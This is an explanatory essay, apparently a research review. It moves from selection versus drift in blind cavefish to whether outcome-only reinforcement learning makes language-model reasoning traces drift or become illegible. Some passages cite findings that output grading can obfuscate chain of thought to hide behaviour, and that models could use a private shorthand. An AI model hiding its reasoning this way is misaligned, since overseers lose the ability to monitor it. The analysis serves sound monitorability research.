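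A second candidate is a habit of swimming towards vibrations, which helps cavefish catch food in the dark. Masato Yoshizawa and colleagues traced it to two genomic regions that also affect eye size, and argued that selection for the behaviour had reduced the eyes. Gunter and Meyer reply that separate genes lying close together would give the same result. In *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish may facilitate the evolution of an adaptive behavior*, Borowsky (2013) says the data don't support Yoshizawa's team's argument and thinks that direct selection, drift and pleiotropy probably all contribute.

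The best-supported example of pleiotropy in these fish involves pigment. When researchers disabled the gene *oca2* in surface fish, the fish lost their dark pigment and slept less. The gene shows signs of positive selection in several cave populations, although nobody has shown that sleeping less helps a fish in a cave.

### Which way the genes push

Protas and colleagues looked for traces of selection in the direction of each genetic change. If a trait has drifted without selection, they reasoned, some of the changes that accumulated should have increased it and others reduced it. If selection has pushed the trait one way, nearly all the changes should point that way. Their test had three steps:

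1. They crossed fish from Pachón cave with surface fish and bred from the hybrids, producing 539 descendants that each carried a different mixture of cave and surface DNA.
2. At 178 places in the DNA they checked which version each fish had inherited, and looked for regions where the version went with the size of the eye or lens, or with the number of pigment cells.
3. For each region they recorded whether the cave version increased or reduced the trait.

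They found eight regions that affect eye size and six that affect lens size. Two regions affect both, so there are 12 in total. In all 12, the cave version made the eye or lens smaller. Of the 13 regions that affect pigment cells, the cave version reduced the number of cells in eight and increased it in five.

A simple sign test treats each region as a coin toss. The chance that all 12 would point towards smaller eyes is

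(1/2)^12 = 1/4,096 ≈ 0.0002

For pigment, the chance of getting at least eight reductions in 13 coin tosses is about 29%, so that result is unremarkable. Protas and colleagues instead compared the two traits with each other. If the five increases had been scattered at random among all 25 regions, the probability of a split between eyes and pigment at least this uneven would have been 0.039. They concluded that eyes had regressed mainly through selection, and pigment through drift or pleiotropy.

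But a coin toss is a poor model of mutation. Random changes to a working eye are much more likely to spoil it than to enlarge it, and Culver and colleagues object that the pattern may just reflect the kinds of mutation that arise. If 90% of the mutations affecting eye size reduce it, twelve neutral changes would all reduce it with probability 0.9^12, or about 28%. The result would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if fewer than about 78% of such mutations were reductions, and nobody has measured the true percentage.

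The comparison with pigment answers part of this objection, because mutations ought to damage pigment too. But the bias could easily be stronger for a complicated organ than for the number of pigment cells. The pigment results may also depend on sight. *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism* reports a link between blindness and darker colouring in hybrids, so some regions that seem to add pigment might do so by impairing vision.

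Another difficulty is that biologists tend to apply the test to traits that already differ greatly, and those often show one-sided changes even without selection. H. Allen Orr, the geneticist who devised the test, proposed a correction that considers only random arrangements of the effects that produce a difference at least as large as the real one, and calculates how often those are equally one-sided. Rice and Townsend (2012), in *Resampling QTL Effects in the QTL Sign Test Leads to Incongruous Sensitivity*, showed that this can discard all the evidence. If 12 regions have equal effects and all reduce the eye, only the observed arrangement gives so large a difference, so the corrected test returns a probability of 1 however strong selection was. The direction of the changes is therefore evidence for selection on eyes, but much weaker evidence than the figure of one in 4,096 suggests.

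### Blindness despite sighted arrivals

Fish from the surface still enter many caves, bringing working eye genes. Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, used a mathematical model to study how blindness could evolve despite these arrivals. In each generation of the model, selection favours blindness variants, then migrants from the surface replace a share m of the cave population, and then mutation turns a share u of the working gene copies into blindness variants.

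Without selection, the share of gene copies that cause blindness settles near

(mQ + u) ÷ (m + u)

where Q is their share at the surface. Cartwright and colleagues set u at one in a million and Q at 1%. If one cave fish in 10,000 is a new arrival each generation, only about 2% of copies in the cave will cause blindness, however long the population waits. For neutral variants to become the majority, migration must be about as rare as mutation. In a cave with 1,000 fish, that means one arrival every thousand generations. Estimates for *Astyanax* range from one fish in 10,000 to one in 100 per generation, at least a hundred times too many.

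Selection can overcome migration if it is strong enough. Suppose blindness depends on k genes with equal effects, and a fish with every blindness variant has an advantage s. Each fish carries two copies of each gene, so one variant accounts for only 1/(2k) of the advantage. When a share q of copies cause blindness, the changes per generation are approximately

- **gain from selection:** s × q(1 − q) ÷ 2k
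- **loss from migration:** m × (q − Q)

With 12 genes and blindness variants at a share of one half, selection balances migration when the advantage of blindness is about 47 times the migration rate, which Cartwright and colleagues round to 48. The advantage must then be at least 0.005 at the lowest estimated migration rate and at least 0.5 at the highest. Raising the share of blindness variants to 90% would require selection about five times stronger.

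Such values are high but not unheard of. Cartwright and colleagues cite selective advantages of 0.02 to 0.7 for variants that have spread rapidly in wild populations, and about 0.13 to 0.16 in sticklebacks that lost their armour in fresh water. But a laboratory comparison found no difference in survival between blind and sighted cavefish, in darkness or in light, even though an advantage this large should have been detectable.

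One possible explanation, proposed by the zoologist Ray Lankester in the 1920s, is that fish that can see swim towards light and leave the cave. Their genes leave with them, which has the same effect on the cave population as selection against sight. In the model, even a 2% tendency for sighted fish to leave would considerably help blindness spread. Selection could then remove eyes even if they used no extra energy and didn't reduce survival.

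### Traces across the genome

When selection spreads a variant quickly, the neighbouring DNA spreads with it, leaving a stretch with unusually little variation. Geneticists call this a selective sweep. In *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, Moran, Richards and colleagues (2023) sequenced 248 fish and searched for sweeps in seven cave and five surface populations. On average, they found signs of selection in 21.3% of the genome in cave populations and 14.3% in surface populations (p = 0.037). A sharp drop in population size, such as when a few fish colonise a cave, can also reduce variation and look like a sweep. Their method allows for past changes in population size, and the difference remained when they assumed the same history for every population.

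Genes in regions linked to eye size were only slightly over-represented among those under selection. They made up 23% of all genes and 26% of those with sweeps in at least one cave population but not at the surface. Among genes that had changed repeatedly across all seven cave populations, the figure was 35%. These regions contain thousands of genes, so the enrichment does not show that selection favoured small eyes themselves. One of the repeatedly changed genes in these regions is *shha*, a hedgehog gene, which reopens the possibility that the older mapping studies seemed to rule out.

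The timing also fits selection. The variants in sweeps near genes for cave traits date from about 150,000 to 190,000 generations ago, close to the estimated time when the fish entered the caves. Variants linked to losses such as reduced eyes were no younger than those linked to improved senses or metabolism. If the eyes had gradually decayed from disuse after selection improved the other senses, we would expect the variants linked to losses to be younger.

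### The case for neutral loss

Horst Wilkens, a German geneticist, has argued for about fifty years that eye and pigment loss in cavefish came from neutral mutations and drift. His main evidence is that eyes vary unusually widely among hybrids and recent arrivals in caves, as relaxed selection should produce. Culver and colleagues agree that relaxed selection would increase variation, but note that migration and some kinds of selection also do.

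Critics used to say that neutral loss would take too long. That depends heavily on the mutation rate. Culver and colleagues give a formula for the chance that neutral damaged copies have completely replaced a working gene after t generations:

chance of replacement = 1 − (4Nu + 1) × exp(−ut)

In an isolated cave with an effective population (N) of 200, the chance of neutral loss after 175,000 generations is 16% if the mutation rate (u) is one in a million. It is 82% if the rate is one in 100,000, a value that neutral models of cavefish have used. Neutral loss is therefore feasible in a sealed cave, though this doesn't show that it happened. It is much less plausible in caves that sighted fish keep entering.

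Culver and colleagues call the choice between selection and neutral mutation a false dichotomy. Neutral mutations will accumulate wherever selection is absent, and selection will act wherever variants affect survival or reproduction, so both must have occurred. They complain that most studies show only that one process could have caused the loss, without testing the other. They also think the debate has neglected how the cave directly affects development. For instance, the low conductivity of cave water may expose inherited differences that stay hidden in rivers, allowing selection to act on them immediately.

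Selection and the build-up of mutations in unused genes both contributed to eye loss, but the balance between them still matters. The migration rates and the age of the selective sweeps make it likely that selection drove much of the early eye loss, while the broken genes suggest that accumulated mutations caused much of the later damage. It is still unclear whether selection acted against eyes themselves or in favour of something linked to them.

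### Telling neglect from selection

Several observations can help separate the two, provided that researchers rule out other causes of the same pattern.

| What to compare | If neglect acts alone | If selection removes the trait | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of loss | Limited by the supply of damaging mutations | Can be much faster | A high mutation rate also speeds up loss |
| Direction of changes | Matches that of new mutations | More one-sided than new mutations | The bias of new mutations is often unknown |
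| Arrival of working genes | Keeps the trait common | Trait can still disappear | Newcomers may not breed |
| Separate populations | Damage falls in different places | The same genes often change early | Long genes are larger targets for mutation |
| DNA around the variants | Ordinary variation | Unusually little variation | A population crash has a similar effect |

Culver and colleagues want researchers to test individual cave variants, which gene editing now makes possible. A researcher could put one eye-reducing variant into surface fish, then raise them in the dark beside unedited siblings, some with plenty of food and some with little. If the edited fish did no better or worse under realistic cave conditions, neglect would be enough to explain the variant's spread. If they did better only when food was scarce, saving energy would be the likely reason. To test for pleiotropy, the researcher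 could also remove the eyes of both groups at an early age. Any advantage the edited fish still had would have to come from an effect of the variant other than eye loss.

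## Does the theory of relaxed selection carry over to reinforcement learning?

Population geneticists use a small model to work out what happens to a trait when there is no selection on it and nothing else affects it. A similar model of reinforcement learning needs only two styles of reasoning trace. When reward ignores style, the style drifts at random, with no tendency to decay. Even a small difference in how often the two styles lead to correct answers soon matters more than this drift.

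### A model with two styles

Suppose a language model writes either a clear trace or a garbled one, and a single adjustable number, θ, sets the probability p of a clear one:

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−θ))

The parameter θ is the log odds (logit) that a trace is clear, so half the traces are clear at θ = 0, about 73% at θ = +1, and about 27% at θ = −1. The answer is right with probability q whether or not the trace is clear, so clarity is exactly neutral.

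At each training step the model makes n attempts. Let c be 1 for a clear trace and 0 for a garbled one, and let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest policy-gradient method, which adjusts a model to make well-rewarded attempts more probable, then changes θ by

change in θ = h × average of (r − q)(c − p)

Here h is the step size. The term (c − p) is positive for clear traces and negative for garbled ones, so it gives the direction that makes the attempt more probable. The term (r − q) reverses that direction if the answer was wrong. The baseline q serves the same purpose as the group's mean reward in DeepSeek's formula.

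Since style and correctness are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the two expected values, and both are zero. Training therefore has no tendency to make traces clearer or less clear. But any particular batch will be lopsided by luck. The two terms have variances q(1 − q) and p(1 − p), which multiply, and averaging over n attempts divides the result by n:

variance of the change in θ = h² × q(1 − q) × p(1 − p) ÷ n

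With h = 1, n = 64 and p = q = 0.5, a typical random step is about 0.031 logits. Random steps partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number. After 1,000 steps, the total is typically about 0.031 × √1,000, or roughly 1 logit. A model that began with half its traces clear might end with 73% clear or, just as likely, 27%.

Genetic drift changes the share of a gene variant with variance p(1 − p) ÷ 2N per generation. The two formulas look alike, and in both a larger sample means less drift. But the genetic formula describes the share p itself, while the training formula describes θ. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the variance of p in training is

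h² × q(1 − q) × [p(1 − p)]³ ÷ n

At p = 0.5 this equals genetic drift in a population of about 2,000 animals. When p is close to 0 or 1, genetic drift continues until one variant disappears, but drift in training almost stops because the rarer style seldom turns up in a batch. If 99% of traces are clear at the start, a typical step is 0.006 logits, and after 1,000 steps the garbled share will usually still be between 0.8% and 1.2%.

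That would be reassuring, because most models write readable prose after pretraining, but it depends on the update rule. A variant called the natural policy gradient divides the step by p(1 − p). The variance of p then has exactly the same form as in genetics, and in this example the equivalent population is only 128 animals. Under that rule, a rare garbled style could spread or vanish quickly by chance.

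### When clear writing helps slightly

Now suppose that clear traces lead to the right answer one percentage point more often than garbled ones. Training then has a direction:

expected change in θ = h × p(1 − p) × advantage = 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 logits per step

This push is much smaller than a random step, but it adds up in full, while random steps partly cancel. Their totals are equal when 0.0025 × t = 0.031 × √t, which happens after about 156 steps. Before then, the direction in which the style moves depends mostly on luck, and afterwards it depends mostly on the difference in success. The crossover doesn't depend on the step size, but it comes sooner with larger batches, after about 10 steps with 1,024 attempts per step. If the advantage is ten times smaller, the crossover takes a hundred times as long.

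| Clear traces at the start | What acts on style | Clear traces after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Chance alone | Usually 27% to 73% |
| 50% | Clear traces right 1 point more often | About 87% on average |
| 99% | Chance alone | Usually 98.8% to 99.2% |
| 99% | Garbled traces right 1 point more often | About 98.9% on average |

In this model, a rare style spreads slowly even when it has an advantage. The garbled traces in the last row would need nearly 11,000 steps to reach half of the total. Selection against clarity would cause this spread, not neglect. As in biology, neglect can explain a change only when any difference in success is too small to outweigh chance.

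Outcome-only reward can select one form of trace over another. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to multiply together 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples showed every intermediate product, and the rest gave only the result. After pretraining, long responses, which included the intermediate products, were right almost every time, and short ones about half the time. If training keeps only the correct attempts and imitates them, the odds of a long response double each round, from 1:3 to 2:3 to 4:3, so long responses are the majority after two rounds. In the experiments, reinforcement learning that scored only the final number soon made nearly all responses long and raised accuracy from chance to 100%.

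Larger models show a similar pattern. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) sorted responses to arithmetic puzzles and harder mathematics by reasoning method. They measured each method's success rate by having models continue from partial solutions that used it. After RLVR, models used the more successful methods more often, while a given method's success rate sometimes hardly changed.

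A KL penalty limits drift. Suppose it has a weight of 0.01 and the reference model writes clearly half the time. Near that point the pull is about 0.0025 logits per step for every logit of distance. Random steps and the pull balance when the typical distance is

√(h × q(1 − q) ÷ (2 × weight × n)) = √(0.25 ÷ 1.28) ≈ 0.44 logits

The share of clear traces then usually stays between 39% and 61%, however long training lasts. The penalty is less effective against selection. A one-point advantage (0.01) shifts the balance by 0.01 divided by the penalty's weight, which is 1 logit here. At DeepSeek's weight of 0.001, the shift would be 10 logits, even if the developers had never replaced the reference.

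### Hitchhiking and shared weights

Because training credits every word of a successful attempt, a useless word can hitchhike on a useful step. Suppose half of the attempts include a check of the arithmetic, which raises the success rate from 40% to 60%. An odd word appears in 60% of the attempts with the check and 40% of those without it. Attempts containing the word are right 52% of the time, and the others 48%. Although the word has no effect on success, training reinforces it as much as a style that itself raised success by four points.

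The push toward the odd word fades once every attempt includes the check, because attempts with the word are then no better than those without it. Nothing then removes the word unless it does harm. Similarly, a neutral gene variant stays common after a beneficial neighbour has carried it through a population. But neighbouring genes lie together on a chromosome, whereas a model writes each attempt afresh and can put the check and the odd word in different attempts. The two stay associated only if something in the network or the problems keeps producing them together.

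*A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT*, an openly speculative forum post, uses this mechanism to explain odd vocabulary in traces. It adds that the effect should strengthen during training, because odd words get more reward as the average reward rises. But the usual algorithms give each right attempt less credit as more attempts succeed. DeepSeek's formula gives each right attempt an advantage of +1 when half the attempts are right, but only +0.33 when 90% are. Hitchhiking also doesn't favour strange words over ordinary ones. If a model's successful attempts are mostly in plain English, then plain English gets most of the undeserved credit.

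*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model to find the longest increasing sequence within a list of numbers. With a reward for both the answer and its format, the share of responses containing Python code rose from 35.1% to 100%, although the model didn't work through the code to reach its answer. With a reward for the answer alone, responses became much shorter, but accuracy was similar. The code may have been a hitchhiking style, one that spread without contributing anything, though the experiment did not separate hitchhiking from other causes, such as an indirect effect of the format reward.

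Weights shared between the trace and the final answer can preserve clear writing in the trace, because most final answers have to be readable. Suppose an unreadable answer loses ten percentage points of reward, and a tenth of each correction to the answer's style carries over to the trace. When half of the answers are readable, the trace gets a push of 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0025 logits per step. The push would be the same if clear traces raised success by one percentage point. The corrections shrink once nearly all answers are readable and grow again if answers become less readable, much as purifying selection acts only when damaged genes appear.

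The same connection between answers and traces can also make traces worse. If training makes final answers terse, the trace may become terse too, even when a longer one would help a reader. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that grading outputs can also reshape traces in ways that hide a model's behaviour.

### Training on coin tosses

Rewarding responses at random favors no style of reasoning over another. It also removes selection for right answers, so it relaxes selection more completely than ordinary outcome-only training. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from random rewards. Qwen's style also changed,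 with the share of responses that reasoned in computer code, without running it, rising from 65% to over 90%.

The two-style model predicts wandering, not a large improvement. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, a feature of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. Clipping limits how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its previous value. A token with a probability of 80% can therefore gain up to 16 percentage points, while one at 1% can gain only 0.2. This could favour whatever the model already tends to write, which for this Qwen model was code that often led to right answers. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, written by one of the paper's co-authors, reports that tests without clipping supported this explanation.

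Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that also uses clipping, with two methods that follow the true policy gradient more closely. Under random rewards, those two methods left a Qwen model's performance flat, as theory predicts. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. They also tested GRPO on a choice between two equally good options, a setup almost identical to the two-style model. GRPO tended to favour the option that was more likely at the start, while the simplest policy-gradient method showed no such preference.

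Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) doubt that clipping explains the gains. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, they found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their Qwen runs, and that performance often improved without it and could decline with it. They also saw gains in a stronger Llama model, and suggest that random rewards do less harm to strong models because most of the attempts that happen to be rewarded are correct anyway. When they trained the Qwen model on harder competition problems, its accuracy moved roughly like a random walk.

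Memorised test questions may also have inflated the original result. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the same Qwen model on newly generated calculations and found steady improvement only with correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. According to the review, the explanation is unsettled.

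Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems. They trained published checkpoints, or saved versions, of the open model OLMo-2. At one checkpoint, random rewards raised four of eight runs from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, which uses more carefully chosen data, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

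Mao and colleagues then trained two checkpoints on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average from one set of attempts and 13.7 from another, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9. Since nothing else differed, the effect of a random reward must depend partly on the network being trained.

These experiments show that a model can change a great deal without informative selection. They measured accuracy and sometimes the use of code, but not legibility, so they don't show whether the model's writing decays. The change towards code may also be specific to one model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that correct rewards reduced code use by Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles, while random rewards had no clear effect. If GRPO does favour whatever was more common at the start, it should tend to preserve clear writing in a model that already writes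 clearly.

### Why training tends to stay near its starting point

There is more evidence that reinforcement learning preserves what a model already does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but lost much more of its earlier ability.

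Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Each update changes the probability of text the model already sometimes writes, whereas fine-tuning can pull it towards text it would almost never write. They tested this on the science questions with four training methods. The two that used the model's own attempts kept it closer to its starting point than the two that used outside examples, whether or not the method also learned from wrong answers.

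Shenfeld and colleagues also proved a mathematical version of the claim. Under simplifying conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward ends at a model that earns a perfect score. Of the perfect models the network can represent, it is the closest to the starting model, measured by KL divergence. Many different models can earn a perfect score, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the reward does not favor any of them. Dymetman calls the closest of all perfect models the filtered model. It writes what the starting model would write if someone deleted every wrong attempt.

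If 90% of a model's traces are clear and both styles are right equally often, deleting the wrong attempts doesn't select for either style, and 90% of the filtered model's traces are clear too. If clear traces are right 60% of the time and garbled ones 30%, the clear share rises to about 95%. With those success rates reversed, the filter selects against clarity, but the clear share falls only to 82%.

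This conclusion depends on the model being able to learn to answer correctly in either style. If each style has a fixed success rate, as in the two-style model, the model can improve only by using the better style more, and training keeps increasing its use. Particular reasoning methods sometimes succeed about as often after RLVR as before it, which suggests that real training can work this way. The theorem also leaves out the random variation in finite batches, which causes drift.

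According to Dymetman, when a network can't represent the filtered model exactly, weakening the KL penalty tends to concentrate the network's output on a few correct responses. A style could then become dominant because those responses happened to use it.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that how far a model had moved on the new task predicted how much it forgot, but they tested only small and medium-sized models. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found that distance can be a poor predictor. Two training methods moved a model almost equally far, yet it kept 83% of its earlier performance under one and 95% under the other. A light run of reinforcement learning moved it about as far with almost no loss of earlier performance, though accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 44.8% to 47.2%. All of these tests measured abilities, which a model could keep while its traces became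 harder to read.

### Where the analogy fails

In biology, traits no longer under selection decay because mutation never stops. Training has no such steady source of random damage. A network's weights change only through updates, and in on-policy training those updates come from text the model itself wrote, so reward can't directly reinforce a garbled phrase that the model never writes. The closest equivalent to mutation is that an update based on one piece of text also changes the probability of others as a side effect.

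The random-reward experiments give a rough idea of whether such side effects build up. Oertell and colleagues saw no decline with the two methods that stay closer to the true gradient. But Chen and colleagues, citing the work on spurious rewards, note that base Llama models reliably got worse. So damage can occur without selection, but it doesn't seem to build up steadily enough for anyone to calculate when a model would lose its readable traces, as geneticists can for an unused gene.

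Relaxed selection usually increases variation, whereas RLVR often leaves a model with fewer ways of solving a problem. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) modelled a training method on evolution and had to add variation themselves. They rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of attempts, then gave extra credit for reasoning that differed from the rest. They also added a term to the training objective that keeps word choice varied, which they compare to a higher mutation rate. On a competition test, the full method at least doubled the share of problems that a small Qwen model could solve within 16 tries, compared with rewarding agreement alone.

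Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and most of the useful ones disappear by chance. Policy-gradient training estimates which direction raises the reward, using every attempt in the batch. In the two-style model, after about 600 steps, training has about a 98% chance of having shifted toward a style with a one-point advantage. Training is therefore much better than evolution at exploiting small advantages, including any that garbled writing might have.

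A reasoning model uses its written reasoning, unlike a cavefish, which doesn't use its eyes. Each new word depends on the words before it, so garbling that loses information the model needs will lead to wrong answers, and rewarding only the answer will select against it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that on hard mathematics problems, where the model needed its reasoning, answer-only training improved both measures of reasoning quality and made the traces clearer. However, this selection only keeps the reasoning readable to the model, which could still use a private shorthand that people can't understand.

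Reinforcement learning also differs from evolution in a cave because developers can intervene. They can save a copy of the model every few hundred steps and return to it if the traces deteriorate, so Dollo's law need not apply. They can also change the reward as soon as they notice a problem. But they introduce new selection pressures, such as length penalties meant to save computing time, for reasons unrelated to readability.

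## Has outcome-only reward been shown to make language drift?

Years before reasoning models existed, researchers found that pairs of networks sending each other messages could drift away from ordinary English when rewarded only for completing a task. For the reasoning traces of a single model, the most direct evidence comes from Sullivan and Koller, who proved in October 2026 that outcome-only reward permits unlimited drift. They also found that such reward left two of three small models with less legible traces than supervised fine-tuning did. But neither result shows that a model's traces became less readable than they were before training.

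### Agents that drifted from English

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained networks to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. The networks first imitated 5,808 human negotiations, then practised against each other for points. When reinforcement learning updated both bargainers, their messages diverged from human language. The researchers therefore stopped updating one and gave the other an imitation update after every four reinforcement learning updates. Even so, the trained network's perplexity on human messages, a measure of how much they surprised it, rose slightly, from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that this need not mean its English got worse, because a tougher bargainer also has different things to say.

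Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured drift more directly. One network translated French picture captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the probability the second network assigned to the correct German. BLEU scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely each translation matches a human one.

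| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial translation training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German translator only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, rewarded for the German alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with an added reward for plausible English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with added rewards for plausible English and for matching the picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Rewarding only the German cut the English score by more than half. Training only the second network, which left the English unchanged, achieved about three-quarters of the improvement in German.

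Both grammar and meaning drifted. One English message left out the man in the picture and repeated "table" several times, but the second network still produced the German word for "man". In another run, the first network used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human translation had "child". Rewarding plausible English fixed much of the grammar, but words still sometimes changed meaning. Lee and colleagues saw no such swaps once they also rewarded messages for matching the picture.

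Meaning can drift even when every sentence is good English. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), one network described a picture so that another could pick it out from a pair. In one version, the speaker first learned to write English captions, then trained on a reward for its partner's correct choices, with no KL penalty. It then produced messages like "it is camping camping". Its partner chose correctly 82% of the time, and human listeners were correct 62% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

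The researchers then limited the speaker to captions that people had written for the picture. When both networks could also adjust how they processed images, the partner picked the right picture 96% of the time and people did so 88% of the time. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The partner still picked the right one, because the two networks had come to use the sentence for something more specific. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift, and a test of grammar or fluency would not detect it.

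Whether reward pulls words away from their English meanings can depend on where training starts. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analysed a game with two messages, "push red" and "push blue". The sender uses them as an English speaker would with probability i, and the receiver interprets them as an English speaker would with probability e. The pair succeeds with probability

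i × e + (1 − i) × (1 − e)

The networks always succeed if both use English or if both swap the two meanings. Jacob and colleagues proved that training ends in the swapped code whenever i + e, the sum of the receiver's and sender's rates of correct English use, starts below 1. For example, a receiver that starts out interpreting messages correctly 60% of the time will unlearn English if the sender starts at 30%. If the sum starts above 1, training moves both networks towards perfect English. On this account, outcome-only reward should reinforce the ordinary meanings of words in a model that already uses them reliably.

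Reward can also select for a particular change of meaning. Jacob and colleagues trained networks on a strategy game in which one network chose among 500 fixed English commands and another carried them out. The grammar could not drift, but the second network sometimes built spearmen when told to build swordsmen. Spearmen were slightly stronger, so this substitution helped win games. By contrast, using "punk" for "child" had no obvious advantage.

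### What the three theorems prove

A reasoning model both writes its trace and reads it back, so a private code needs no second network. Sullivan and Koller asked how far such a model could move from human language. They define language drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) )

Here z is the trace, y is the answer, π is the model, and P is the distribution of what people would write. The KL divergence is the average of ln(P ÷ π) over human texts. It is zero when the model matches people exactly, and it grows without limit as the model's probability of producing something people do write approaches zero. Nobody can calculate P, so the theorems treat it as fixed but unknown.

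1. Outcome-only reward permits unlimited drift. Among all sequences of models π₀, …, πₙ whose expected reward never falls, sup LD(πₙ) = ∞.
2. Supervised fine-tuning limits drift. Among all sequences whose fit to the example texts never gets worse, sup LD(πₙ) ≤ γ for some finite γ.
3. Any limit on drift lowers the best possible reward. For every limit ε there is a looser limit δ > ε under which the best model earns more.

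To prove the first theorem, Sullivan and Koller imagine a model that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the most probable correct answer. Blending more and more of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, and drift grows without limit. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them, because it constructs the blend directly instead of following the steps of training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that real training tends to end near its starting point. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that RLVR allows drift without in itself causing it, and that a particular fine-tuning run could drift further than a particular RLVR run.

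The second theorem offers less protection than it seems. Suppose the starting model's KL divergence from the example texts is 30, summed over a whole trace. A model that reproduces the examples 1% of the time and writes gibberish otherwise has a divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6. It fits the examples better than the starting model, so it counts as a possible result of fine-tuning. In practice, fine-tuning keeps traces readable because it pushes every word towards a readable example, an effect the theorem doesn't include.

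The third theorem depends on people's mistakes. The best possible model never gives a wrong answer, but people sometimes do. The model therefore gives zero probability to something people write, which makes its drift infinite whatever its traces look like. For example, suppose people solve a problem 90% of the time. A model writes their correct and incorrect solutions word for word, but produces the correct ones with probability a. Its drift is

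0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ a) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ (1 − a))

| What the model writes | Correct answers | Language drift |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, in human proportions | 90% | 0 |
| Human solutions, fewer wrong ones | 99% | 0.14 |
| Human solutions, one in a million wrong | 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| Only correct human solutions | 100% | Infinite |
| Gibberish half the time, otherwise as people write | 90% | 0.69 |
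| Gibberish 99% of the time, otherwise as people write | 90% | 4.6 |

By this definition, a model that writes only clear, correct human solutions has drifted further than one that almost always writes gibberish. The measure combines language quality with answer accuracy, much as perplexity did for the bargaining networks.

Sullivan and Koller concede that a model can satisfy the third theorem by changing only its answers, but they argue that this would still be language drift. They reason that if people usually fail at a task, and a model keeps their reasoning traces but gives better answers, it must be writing faulty reasoning followed by correct answers, so the reasoning no longer means what it did. But the model could instead write sound human solutions more often and faulty ones less often, as in the table. Even if no person has solved the problem, a solution could be in plain English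 and still be very unlikely as human writing.

The theorem also gives no estimate of how much reward would be lost by limiting drift. In the example, all but one answer in a million can still be correct under a limit of 1.06. Lee and colleagues' networks translated better when the reward favoured plausible English, probably because it steered training towards better solutions. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's language reward in support of their theorem, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports only a slight loss on coding and comparable results in mathematics. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model in which a similar reward restored the intended language with no loss of accuracy. Sullivan and Koller did not test the third theorem experimentally.

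### Three small models and school mathematics

They compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They used small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen that had only been pretrained. After searching for the best settings, they trained each model five times with each method, for 30 runs in total. The RLVR runs used DAPO, a variant of the GRPO algorithm, with an outcome-only reward.

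To measure legibility, they cut each trace off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three other small models read each fragment without seeing the problem and guessed the answer it was leading to. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The legibility gap in the table is the area under the curve of the readers' scores across the cut-off points for RLVR traces, minus the same area for fine-tuned traces. A negative gap means RLVR traces were harder to follow.

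| | Llama (1B) | Gemma (1B) | Qwen (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
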